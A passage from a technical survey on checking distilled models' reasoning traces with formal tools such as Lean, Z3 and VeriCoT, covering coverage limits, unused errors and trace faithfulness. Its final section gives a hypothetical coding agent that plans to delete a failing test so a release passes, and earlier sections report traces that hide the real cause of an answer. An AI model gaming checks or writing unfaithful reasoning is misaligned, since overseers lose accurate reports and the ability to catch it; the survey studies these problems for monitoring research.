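Unlike the translation checks above, this method has been tested on faulty reasoning. On the expert-labeled solutions in Hard2Verify, Barkallah and colleagues compared it with an ordinary judge, a model that assessed the whole solution at once. After eight runs each, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but pseudo-formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. On 16 attempts to prove research-level results, one run of pseudo-formalization found 66% of the errors that expert referees had reported, compared with 54% for the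 ordinary judge, at almost the same precision. That test had only 24 errors, so the difference is about three.

The instructions forbid the rewriting model to "silently fix the proof", but the researchers didn't measure how often it did so. The method can catch such a fix at two points, because both the faithfulness check and the final model use the original proof. Removing the faithfulness check reduced performance only slightly, but removing the final model's review of the reported errors made the method worse than the ordinary judge. Checking those errors against the original proof therefore seems to matter more than perfecting the rewritten version.

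Pseudo-formalization gives up the guarantee that a proof checker provides, because a language model decides whether each module is correct. But it can handle mathematics that Mathlib doesn't cover and vague steps that are hard to state in Lean. Barkallah and colleagues consider it a complement to autoformalization. An auditor could use it to find each step's premises, then translate the modules that Lean can express and leave the rest to a model judge.

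### Students that write for a solver

If the student writes its reasoning in a formal language, nobody has to translate it afterward. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to solve problems by writing programs for Z3. The student states the premises and a possible conclusion as formulas, runs Z3, reads the result, and revises the program if necessary before answering.

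To show that a conclusion follows, the student has to check that the premises are consistent and that adding the negation of the conclusion makes them inconsistent. Checking that the conclusion is consistent with the premises isn't enough. For example, "all cats are animals" and "Tom is an animal" are consistent with Tom being a cat, but also with Tom being a dog.

The training is a form of distillation with a stricter filter than usual. The teacher, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, attempted each problem several times without seeing the answer. The researchers kept an attempt as an example for the student only if it reached the right answer and included a nontrivial program that used material from the problem and got a result from Z3. After training on these examples, the student learned to prefer them to failed or poorly supported attempts.

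On 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it solved in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. Its programs also improved by two automated measures. The share of Z3 calls that ended in an error fell from 41.3% to 19.0%, and the share in which Z3 found the formulas inconsistent, as a proof by contradiction requires, rose from 12.3% to 35.3%.

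These figures don't show that the programs translate the problems faithfully. The test of whether a program uses material from the problem looks for matching pieces of text, so a program that reverses a condition can still pass. Removing this test and the one for trivial programs from the training filter lowered the share of problems solved in all four attempts on five hard benchmarks only slightly, from 40.9% to 40.3%. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic check can certify that a program preserves the meaning of a problem.

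A separate translator can no longer silently correct the student's mistakes, because any mistake in the program is the student's own. But the student now has to translate the problem, and if it leaves out a premise, Z3 will give a correct result for the wrong problem, so an auditor would still have to compare the program with the question.

The larger drawback is that Z3 no longer checks an ordinary trace. The student can still write explanations around its programs, but Z3 doesn't check them, so they could contain any of the errors found in other distilled models. A developer who is free to choose how a new student reasons may accept this, but the approach doesn't help someone who needs to audit a distilled model that already writes its reasoning in prose.

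## Claims that a formal checker cannot settle

The case for the audit also depends on being able to express the student's wrong steps in a formal language, which is harder outside mathematics. In medicine, law and everyday planning, a translator can still turn most sentences into formulas, but the checker's verdict may depend on facts and judgments that someone has to supply.

### Facts, judgments and exceptions

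Many steps make empirical claims, and logic can't determine whether those claims are true. One example is the step from the medical audit that confused impaired dilution of urine with impaired concentration. Kidneys dilute urine to get rid of excess water and concentrate it to save water, so a patient can have one problem without the other. A translator could write the step like this:

```lean
theorem kidney {Patient : Type}
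    (CannotDilute CannotConcentrate : Patient → Prop)
    (rule : ∀ p, CannotDilute p → CannotConcentrate p)
    (p : Patient) (h : CannotDilute p) : CannotConcentrate p :=
  rule p h
```

Lean accepts this proof because the conclusion follows from the premise labeled "rule", which is the student's false assumption. The two conditions have no medical meaning in Lean, so the same proof would work for any other pair. Leaving out the rule wouldn't help, because correct medical steps also fail without their medical premises. If the auditor added a trusted statement that some patients who cannot dilute urine can still concentrate it, a solver could find that it contradicts the rule. But the auditor would first need a medical source for that statement.

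Other steps use terms that depend on judgment. Suppose a student writes, "The tenant gave ten days' notice, so the notice was reasonable." If the translator leaves "reasonable" undefined, a prover can neither prove nor refute the step. If the translator defines it as at least seven days, the prover can prove the step, and if at least fourteen, the prover can refute it. Either verdict depends on a number that the translator made up. An auditor can handle an ambiguous mathematical statement by translating each reading, but a vague term has too many possible readings for that.

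Medicine has many such terms. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of dementia diagnosis in which independent raters agreed with the final consensus diagnosis 78.3% of the time. Agreement was lowest for mild cognitive impairment, at 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A formal definition of the condition would hide this disagreement without resolving it.

People also make defeasible inferences, which are sensible but can be overturned by new facts. "The train leaves at 8:00 and takes 40 minutes, so I'll arrive before 9:00" is reasonable, but it fails if there is a strike. In the logic that Lean and Z3 use, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A translator can therefore leave the inference invalid, or make it valid by adding the false premise that trains always run on time.

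Jiang and colleagues mention a medical mistake of this type, in which a step rules out a disease only because a common but nonessential symptom is absent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of a clinic's coughing patients have pneumonia, and that fever occurs in 80% of those patients and 30% of the others. For a patient without a fever, the probability of pneumonia is

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.2}{0.2\times 0.2+0.8\times 0.7}\approx 7\%.$$

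A trace can therefore correctly conclude "no fever, so pneumonia is less likely," but not "no fever, so it isn't pneumonia." Lean could check this arithmetic but not the three percentages behind it. Most traces don't give such numbers, and without them a prover couldn't prove either conclusion.

Distillation may do the most harm to steps that weigh uncertain evidence. In the medical audit, the error rate the judge reported for steps that raised or compared possible diagnoses rose from 31.1% to 61.8%, a larger increase than for any other type of step. The evidence that these steps suffer most is weak, though, because when the researchers hid the right answer from the judge, the rate rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, an increase that could have been due to chance.

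### How VeriCoT supplies missing premises

In mathematics, a counterexample usually shows that a step is wrong. Outside mathematics, almost every step has a counterexample in the strict logical sense, because people don't write down what everyone knows. For example, "Charlie was born in 2005, so he is at most 18 in 2023" doesn't follow without a premise relating age to birth year.

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a system that looks for these missing premises. VeriCoT goes through a trace one step at a time:

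1. A language model translates the step into first-order logic, which can express claims about all or some members of a group. It reuses the vocabulary of earlier steps and adds new terms where necessary. If repeated attempts fail, VeriCoT labels the step untranslatable.
2. Z3 tests whether the statements accepted so far contradict the step. If they do, VeriCoT reports a contradiction.
3. Z3 tests whether those statements entail the step, meaning that the step must be true if they are. If so, the step passes.
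4. If the statements neither contradict nor entail the step, a language model proposes extra premises from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates them, discards any that conflict with what it has already accepted, and runs the entailment test again. If the step still doesn't follow, VeriCoT labels it ungrounded.
5. Optionally, a judging model decides whether each document premise really comes from the document and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable.

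A trace passes only if every step does. In the paper's main example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023.

| Step in the trace | Premise added | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | Question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the year minus the birth year | Common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies | A child who is under 21 and lives with a parent qualifies | Document |
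| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | None | |

The second step follows because 2023 − 2005 = 18. The third follows because anyone 18 or younger is also under 21. The last follows from the first three. If the trace had concluded that Charlie does not qualify, Z3 would have found a contradiction.

By Feng and colleagues' own definitions, VeriCoT would not report a contradiction if the second step had wrongly put Charlie's age at 15 or less, although they write that it would. The common-sense premise makes him at most 18, so he could still be 15. To refute the wrong step, VeriCoT would also need a lower limit, such as that a person's age is at least the year minus the birth year, minus one, which would make Charlie 17 or 18.

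Without that lower limit, the language model could propose "Charlie is at most 15" as a premise. Z3 would find it consistent with everything so far, the step would follow from it, and only the judging model could catch the error. Whether VeriCoT catches the error therefore depends on which premises the language model supplies.

### What a pass adds

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of questions. ProofWriter consists of small artificial worlds with rules such as "If something is big then it visits the rabbit." BioASQ has biomedical questions with accompanying research abstracts, and SARA has questions about US tax law. The paper's "precision" is the share of passing traces whose final answer is right. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

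| Test | Pass rate | Precision | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy when the trace failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% |

On ProofWriter, a pass is good evidence that the answer is right, but on BioASQ it adds very little evidence. About 86 of the 340 BioASQ traces passed, and they contained only two or three more right answers than expected from 86 traces chosen at random, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference on SARA is larger, but it is also uncertain because only about 56 traces passed.

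Low coverage also makes a failure hard to interpret. An auditor who flagged every failed BioASQ trace would flag about 75% of the traces and catch about 79% of the wrong answers, while flagging 75% at random would catch about 75%. Some flagged traces with right answers may contain wrong steps, and those flags would be useful. But nobody labeled the steps, so we don't know how many there are.

The passes depend heavily on premises that the language model adds. When Feng and colleagues stopped the model from adding them, the pass rate fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. The judging model considered 87.3% of the document premises on BioASQ to be supported by their source, but people did not check its judgments. At that rate, a trace that needed five such premises would have about an even chance of containing at least one unsupported premise, assuming independent errors.

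VeriCoT may also miss many of the steps that most need checking. One tax trace failed because a step said there "might be jurisdictional implications", and VeriCoT can't translate this kind of possibility. Such hedging is common in medicine. Jiang and colleagues found that steps with words like "may" and "likely" were about 24 percentage points more likely to contain an error than steps without them, both before and after distillation. If a translator often fails on these steps, the remaining ones will make the trace look more reliable than it is.

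Feng and colleagues then gave VeriCoT's reports to the model and asked it to revise its failed traces. In the tax example, the model deleted the sentence about jurisdiction, and the trace passed. The sentence wasn't needed for the answer, but another trace might lose a useful caveat in the same way. Revision raised the pass rate on ProofWriter from 45.2% to 60.1%, while accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On BioASQ, the pass rate rose by 8.1 points and accuracy by 0.6. A higher pass rate may therefore mean only that the revised traces are easier to check.

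### VeriCoT before and after distillation

The researchers also ran VeriCoT on a student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after distillation from a teacher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests of the Lean systems did not include this comparison. One copy of the student learned from randomly chosen teacher traces, and another learned from traces that had passed both VeriCoT and the judging model. The researchers gave a third copy further training on pairs of traces to teach it to prefer the one that passed.

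| Training | BioASQ pass rate | BioASQ accuracy | ProofWriter pass rate | ProofWriter accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 77.4% | 21.8% | 47.5% |
| Random traces | 22.9% | 78.5% | 24.6% | 47.3% |
| Passing traces | 22.9% | 79.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Passing traces, then preferences | 26.8% | 79.4% | 27.8% | 51.8% |

Ordinary distillation left the pass rate on BioASQ unchanged, but this doesn't show that the student's biomedical reasoning was as sound as before. A new false fact can pass if the language model supplies it as a premise and the judge accepts it, and more than three-quarters of the traces failed both before and after distillation. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the medical audit, which also used a different student and teacher.

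Selecting training traces with VeriCoT improved accuracy over random selection by 1.2 points on BioASQ and 3.8 on ProofWriter. The checker may therefore be useful for filtering training data, even though its verdict on a single biomedical trace is not very informative. But the student trained on passing traces did not produce passing traces more often than the one trained on random traces. Its pass rate rose only after training that directly rewarded passing.

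### Tests with everyday knowledge

A better test of an audit compares its verdicts with human labels of the reasoning itself. *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) ran such a test on reasoning written by language models, using 120 examples from each of two question sets. Its system also translates the text for Z3 and lets a language model add common knowledge. The system rejects a translation as cheating if the translator adds the conclusion itself as common knowledge, but this check would not catch an added premise that merely implies the conclusion.

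On MuSiQue, where a question requires combining several facts, FoVer with GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 74.2% of examples, compared with 55.0% when GPT-4o judged the reasoning directly. On StrategyQA, where the questions depend more on unstated everyday knowledge, agreement was 59.2% for FoVer and 79.2% for the direct judge. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, FoVer was also better than the direct judge on MuSiQue and worse on StrategyQA.

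With GPT-4o, adding common knowledge raised FoVer's score on StrategyQA from 50.8% to 59.2%. On ProofWriter, where the text already includes every necessary rule, it lowered the score from 95.5% to 89.5%. An auditor therefore can't simply tell the translator to add more premises, because the right number depends on how much the text leaves out.

Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, studied the related question of whether models answer better when they translate a problem for Z3 than when they reason in ordinary language. They tested five models on four sets of questions. According to the paper's summary, translation changed accuracy by anywhere from +34.8 points on logical tasks to −44.5 points on factual ones. The full results divide less neatly by task type than this summary suggests. In the table, the first number is accuracy with ordinary reasoning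 and the second is accuracy with Z3.

| Model | ProofWriter | FOLIO | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite | 40.6% to 75.4% | 90.2% to 73.2% | 67.6% to 45.0% |
| o3-mini | 88.9% to 94.2% | 94.5% to 50.0% | 78.3% to 79.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 94.2% to 49.4% | 92.5% to 52.0% | 85.8% to 77.6% |

The 44.5-point loss was on FOLIO, whose logic problems are written in more natural English than ProofWriter's. On ProofWriter, translation raised one model's score by 34.8 points and lowered another's by 44.9. DeepSeek-V3 had the largest loss, 55 points, on another set of logic problems. The effect therefore depends on both the model and the task, so a translator that works well on one set of questions needs a separate test before an auditor uses it on another.

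These figures show how much a translation can lose even when Z3 works perfectly, though they concern answering questions and don't directly measure how well an audit finds errors. The models' own confidence was a poor guide to such failures. Ganguly and colleagues measured how well the probabilities that DeepSeek-V3 assigned to its own words separated bad translations from good ones. The scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

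They then translated the same problem many times and measured how much the structure of the formulas varied. For o3-mini, the score was 0.93 on ProofWriter, although it made few errors there, and 0.74 on StrategyQA. For Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite, the score on ProofWriter was only 0.54. Variation between translations can therefore be a useful warning sign, but not for every model.

### Missing assumptions in contracts

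Contracts seem well suited to logic because they consist largely of explicit rules. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested this with passages from real nondisclosure agreements, in which companies promise to keep information secret. The task is to decide whether each passage supports a given claim about the contract, contradicts it or does neither. The original labels reflected ordinary legal interpretation, but the researchers relabeled 400 examples by a stricter standard, under which a passage supports a claim only if the claim must be true whenever the passage is.

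Of the 109 labels that were changed, 71 went from "supports" to "neither". In one example, the recipient may use information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed", and the claim is that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. Strictly, the claim follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. A lawyer might assume that it does, but a solver can't use that premise unless it is given explicitly.

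People also found the boundary difficult to judge. The two annotators agreed on 81.0% of the labels, and they mostly disagreed about whether a passage supported a claim or left something out.

*Know Your Limits* instructed the translating models to write out the assumptions that contracts rely on. According to the paper's summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, the translations still missed assumptions they needed and added others that had no basis in the text. When one passage said only that a party must return materials on request, the translation added permissions and obligations that continue after the contract ends.

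Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher with the solver (74.5%) than when it classified the examples directly (63.1%). The other four models did worse with the solver. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 45.3% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.1%, both below the 48% reported for always choosing the most common label. With DeepSeek-V3.2's translations, the solver failed to confirm a supported claim in 21.5% of examples and wrongly confirmed an unsupported one in 1.1%. In an audit, such errors would mostly be false alarms.

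Wang and colleagues also asked each model to work out the solver's result itself. The models often reported that a claim was supported or contradicted when running the solver gave "neither". The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding invalid translations, Qwen's rate was 28.6%. An auditor should therefore run the solver and keep its output rather than accept a model's account of what the solver would return.

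### Hidden premises and written rules

The best argument for formal checking outside mathematics is that it turns unstated assumptions into sentences people can review. If an audit listed "patients who cannot dilute urine cannot concentrate it" as a premise of the kidney step, a doctor could reject it immediately. The solver wouldn't have detected that the premise is false, but the doctor could see from the audit that the conclusion depends on it.

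In a biomedical example from the VeriCoT paper, a trace says that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and later that large drug molecules can pass through the same channels. The language model adds the premise that these drug molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and Z3 reports a contradiction. Z3 can't determine which statement is false, or whether the first was meant as a strict limit, but a biologist now has three short statements to check.

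Wang and colleagues propose a similar process for contracts. When a passage doesn't strictly support a claim, the solver would search for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict, and a lawyer would decide whether to accept them. The lawyer wouldn't have to list every relevant assumption in advance, but the researchers haven't yet tested the process with lawyers. The language model also has to propose the right assumptions for the solver to choose from.

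Formal checking is more useful still where an institution has already written down the rules. A tax threshold, an age limit for a benefit or a deadline for an appeal leaves less room for interpretation than a diagnosis. *VERAFI* (2025) describes a method for translating written policies into solver rules, and Amazon offers this method as a commercial service. Each rule comes with a plain-language version, so an expert can review it once and then use it to check many traces. Someone still has to keep the rules up to date. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) also warns that the quality of such translations depends heavily on the model's prompt.

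Planning can also suit this approach if the rules are fixed. *VeryTrace* (2026) converts traces into explicit changes of state that software can check, and uses a language model for the rest. For a trip, a program could confirm that the traveler is in Paris before boarding a train there and has enough money for the ticket, but not that 20 minutes is a sensible allowance for changing trains.

Mechanical checks are useful but limited in engineering, a rule-bound field. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) presents 150 problem templates in which a program computes every intermediate value. Its software recalculates the arithmetic in a model's solution without translating the reasoning into logic. Experts examined 189 of the calculations it flagged in solutions with correct answers and confirmed 171 (90.5%) as real mistakes.

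The researchers then planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with right answers, and the software flagged none of them. For example, a student might write "pressure is force times area" but then divide 100 newtons by 2 square meters to get 50 pascals. Every number is right, so recalculating the arithmetic can't reveal the mistake. Four language models each labeled at most about a third of the misstated rules as errors. A formal audit could catch the error if the auditor supplied the correct formula and the translator kept the solution's wrong formula as written. If the audit instead took its formula from the solution, it would accept the mistake as a premise.

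### Which distillation errors are within reach

How much a formal audit can find therefore depends on where its premises come from. The table shows what the audit needs to find different errors that a distilled model might make outside pure mathematics.

| Error | What the audit needs | Can a checker find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip in a dose or a tax bill | The numbers in the trace | Yes |
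| Wrong use of a written rule | A reviewed formal version of the rule and the facts of the case | Yes |
| Contradiction between two steps | Both steps and any premise that connects them | Yes, but not which step is false |
| False fact | A trusted source that covers the fact | Only with that source |
| Ruling out a disease too confidently | Probabilities or an accepted rule for exclusion | Rarely |
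| Doubtful use of a term such as "reasonable" | A person's judgment | No |

All the positive answers also assume that the translator preserves any error in the written reasoning. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) recommends a similar division of work, using symbolic checks for constraints that software can decide and a combination of methods for open-ended content. An auditor could apply this division by reporting separate results for steps that a solver checked from reviewed premises, steps that passed only because a model supplied a premise, and steps that only a person or a judging model assessed.

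A solver could probably check only a small share of the distilled medical student model's steps from reviewed premises. Most of the model's errors were false medical statements, and few of these would conflict with the patient's details or with another step in the trace. A formal audit without a trusted medical source could therefore find every miscalculated dose and still miss most of the errors that distillation added.

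## Whether a flagged step matters

An audit can be right that a step is wrong and still tell the auditor little, because reasoning models guess, abandon attempts and correct themselves before they answer. Suppose a student model writes this trace for 2x + 3 = 17:

1. 2x + 3 = 17, so 2x = 16.
2. So x = 8.
3. Check: 2 × 8 + 3 = 19, which isn't 17.
4. Subtracting 3 from 17 gives 14, so 2x = 14.
5. So x = 7.

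A prover would refute step 1, and an auditor who counts every error would record one. But the answer depends only on steps 4 and 5, which are both valid.

### Errors that the answer doesn't depend on

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such errors are. It used traces from five models on the 2024 AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Language models split each trace into sentences or parts of sentences, labeled what each part did, and linked it to the earlier parts it drew on. A judging model then decided whether each inference was correct.

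Lee and colleagues sorted the wrong steps into those that never fed into an answer, those that fed into an answer that was still right, and those that fed into a wrong answer.

| Model | Test | Wrong steps | Unused | Fed into a right answer | Fed into a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME | 123 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
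| QwQ-32B | GPQA | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| GPT-oss-120B | AIME | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| GPT-oss-120B | GPQA | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AIME | 83 | 33.7% | 3.6% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | GPQA | 438 | 39.0% | 23.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | AIME | 200 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPQA | 405 | 28.9% | 11.6% | 59.5% |

The first three models are reasoning models and the last two are not. Across the six rows for reasoning models, an average of 79.6% of wrong steps were unused.

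The researchers read 30 of the unused errors themselves. The model had abandoned the approach in 12 cases, corrected the mistake soon afterward in 10, and rejected an assumption in three. Two other errors were irrelevant facts. In the remaining three cases, the annotation had missed a link, so the error may have been used. If the same proportion of the errors labeled unused in DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces were actually used, the share of unused errors falls from 89% to about 80%.

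The judging model also made mistakes. People reviewed 153 of the steps it had flagged and considered 94 clearly wrong, 29 partly wrong and 30 not wrong. When GPT-5.1 repeated the annotation of DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, the share of errors that went unused barely changed, at 89.7%, but the share that contributed to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The finding that most errors go unused is therefore much more reliable than the breakdown of the remaining errors.

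None of the five models was a distilled reasoning model. Lee and colleagues expect other reasoning models to behave similarly, because the three they tested wrote traces with similar structures. That is plausible for student models trained on DeepSeek-R1's long traces, but less so for the medical model that Jiang and colleagues distilled, whose traces averaged seven steps and left little room for abandoned attempts. An auditor would have to measure the unused share of each student model's traces.

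The share could also change during distillation. A student that learns from its teacher to try ideas and drop them will write more wrong steps, even if the final argument for its answer is as sound as before. Counting every error would then make distillation look more harmful than it was.

### Following dependencies back from the answer

An auditor can avoid this problem by using the dependency graph that the audit already needs for translation. The auditor starts from the answer and marks the steps it was inferred from, then the steps those were inferred from, and so on back to the problem statement and background facts. In the example, this marks steps 5 and 4 and the original equation. Step 3 prompted the model to try again, but it isn't a premise of step 4, so the auditor shouldn't follow the link between them. ReasoningFlow's labels show which links to follow because they distinguish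 inferences from links that only start a plan or a check.

Checking only the marked steps also reduces false alarms. If each sound step has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, a flawless 200-step trace has an 87% chance of at least one flag. Checking only 20 of those steps lowers the chance to 18%.

A missing link could hide an important error. On traces that people had annotated, the best language model scored only 0.65 out of 1 at finding and labeling links. A formal audit has a partial safeguard, because the prover receives only the premises in the graph. A proof can succeed without a missing premise only if the conclusion didn't need it. Otherwise the proof will fail, and the auditor will have a reason to look again.

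The audit should make each assumption a premise of the steps that rely on it, rather than flag it as a false claim. A proof by contradiction starts with a false statement on purpose, and a search through cases makes several assumptions that can't all be true. Lee and colleagues found 161 patterns of proof by contradiction and 2,514 of search through cases. For a search through cases, the audit should also check that the cases cover every possibility.

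When a reasoning model explicitly corrected a step, the new version was right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the original, so corrections need checking too. The model's own comments can help an auditor decide which steps to check first. Steps that the model later commented on favorably were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 45.6% for those it commented on negatively.

An answer can be right even if it depends on a wrong step. A student can wrongly infer x = 3 from x² = 9 and still get the right value for x⁴ + x². On GPQA, 399 of DeepSeek-R1's wrong steps were used to reach an answer, and in 156 of those cases (39%) the answer was right. A flag on such a step shows that the written argument fails, which is a reason to look for another argument or check the answer directly.

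### Valid reasoning that didn't produce the answer

The graph shows what each step in the written argument depends on, which may differ from what the model's computation depended on. Lee and colleagues tested this by hiding a step from the model and measuring how much the word probabilities in later steps changed. For QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, these measurements predicted the graph's links little better than assuming that each step depends on the few steps just before it.

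A written trace is causally faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the ideal as information passing from the question to the answer only through the trace. Suppose a student model has memorized that a long product of fractions equals 502. It could still write a valid cancellation that ends in 502, and a proof checker would accept every step even though the answer came from memory.

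An invalid trace can also help a model reach the right answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* describes small models trained on traces in which the first 30% of sentences had been scrambled into a block of text. On problems with 15 operations, the model trained this way wrote no valid traces but answered 75% correctly, compared with 25% for a model trained without traces.

For distilled models, the evidence is mixed. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared the answers models gave before and after reasoning. The multiple-choice questions covered common sense, science, and the kind of analysis found in law-school admission tests. Distilled reasoning models changed their answers in 65% of cases on average, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, and 24% for full reasoning models, which are trained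 further by reinforcement learning.

This suggests that the distilled models' traces influenced their answers. But many of their first answers were little better than guesses. On a set of common-sense questions with five options, the distilled Qwen 32B model was right 19% of the time before reasoning and 86% afterward, compared with 87% and 86% for an instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size. A model that first picks one of five options at random will change its answer about 80% of the time, however it reaches the second one. The 65% figure therefore partly reflects how badly distilled models answer without a trace.

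The result also doesn't show that the traces were correct or complete. In another test, Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted a suggested answer in the prompt, either as the opinion of a Stanford professor or inside a block of metadata. Among cases where the model switched to the suggested answer, they scored how often its trace acknowledged the suggestion, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). For the distilled Qwen 7B model, the score was at least 0.42 for the professor but at most 0.02 for the metadata. Even when the smaller distilled models' traces didn't acknowledge the suggestion, the models often became more confident in the suggested answer as they wrote, so the traces influenced the answer while omitting an important cause of it.

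*Reasoning or Retrieval?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and the 65% result appear to conflict, but they could both be right if distilled models' answers are easier to change in general, whether the influence comes from the trace or from memory. Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models to memorize wrong answers to particular questions and then asked those questions. Distilled models gave the memorized answer more often than models trained by reinforcement learning, and more often wrote a trace that argued for it. They were also more likely to follow a misleading sentence inserted into their traces. The models differed in other ways too, so distillation may not be the only cause. Both effects were weaker in mathematics and logic, where formal audits are most useful.

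*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, using Qwen2.5 models and versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. After each step, it estimated from the model's internal state whether the model had settled on the right answer, and checked whether the trace had stated that answer yet. Across nine models and seven tests, the internal estimate and the trace matched at 61.9% of steps. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the trace is a pretense, since a model may have settled on the answer just before it finishes writing out a sound calculation.

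Distillation had no consistent effect on this measure. Agreement hardly changed for the 7-billion-parameter model, rose by 5.6 percentage points for the 14-billion one and fell by 10.6 points for the 32-billion one, mostly because of a single test. In the most common type of mismatch, the model kept writing after its answer was already fixed. Replacing the text of those steps hardly changed accuracy. Some steps can therefore look essential to the written argument but have almost no effect on the model's answer.

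How much all this matters depends on what the audit is for.

### Trusting an answer

Someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right can ignore errors in steps the answer doesn't depend on, and can ignore whether the written reasoning actually led the model to its answer. If the audit has proved every step from the question to the answer, and the translations are faithful, then the answer follows from the question, even if the model remembered or guessed it.

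The audit has to follow the path through to the final answer. Bhambri and colleagues found that student models sometimes wrote correct steps and then gave a wrong answer, so an audit that stops at the end of the trace could approve a sound argument that doesn't support the answer the model gave. Outside mathematics, a pass also depends on the facts the audit accepted as premises.

If a step on the path to the answer fails, the auditor can use a prover to look for another derivation. Finding one would justify the answer, which is enough for this purpose, even though it would not repair the student's argument.

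### Publishing a trace or training on it

Errors in unused steps matter more when other people will read the trace. A reader may believe a false statement from an abandoned attempt, especially if the model never explicitly withdrew it. An editor could publish only the proved steps that lead to the conclusion, which would give a sound argument but no longer a record of what the model wrote.

A shorter version might also be easier to read. Bhambri and colleagues asked groups of 25 people to rate, on a five-point scale, whether they could follow each step of a trace without confusion. DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 3.46, and short, correct traces generated by a rule scored 4.84. The short traces also had a fixed format, so length was not the only difference.

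Unused errors in training data matter as much as other errors if the student learns from every sentence equally, as Jiang and colleagues' student did. DeepSeek-R1's GPQA traces averaged about 15 flagged steps each, about 13 of them unused. A filter that checks only final answers would miss many of these.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* that omissions and redundant steps can also spread through distillation and datasets that models help to annotate. Following the path back from the answer should expose both, because a step after a gap won't follow from its premises and redundant steps won't be on the path.

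However, deleting every unused error could hurt the student, because it would train on fewer examples of a model noticing and fixing a mistake. Even traces with wrong answers can improve a student's accuracy. A cautious filter might remove only the mistakes that the model doesn't explicitly correct. Researchers could test this by training one student on full traces and another on filtered ones, then auditing both.

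A full pass would show that the training text contains valid steps leading to the answer, but not that the teacher used those steps to find it. The teacher could have worked backwards from the answer, as in the example of the discounted shirt.

### Watching a model for unsafe behavior

Developers also read traces to find out whether a model is doing something it shouldn't. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorized actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things that monitoring can detect. Language models now commonly do this monitoring by reviewing an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

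A proof checker can help with some mistakes but not with judging intentions. Suppose a coding agent writes: "The release requires that no test fails. Only test 12 fails. If I delete test 12, no test will fail, so the release can go ahead." A prover could confirm that the conclusion follows, even though the agent plans to delete a test instead of fixing the code. A harmless agent might make several logical errors while trying to fix the code properly.

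A formal audit may even discard the most important sentence. It would leave out "I'll delete test 12" because the sentence states a plan and makes no claim that could be proved or refuted. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes the purpose of monitoring as looking for an intent to misbehave, and that intent is most likely to appear in a plan.

Unused thoughts therefore matter here, even if they contain no error. If the agent considers deleting the test and then decides against it, the final code doesn't change, but a developer would want to know that the agent considered it. An audit that follows dependencies back from the result would skip that thought.

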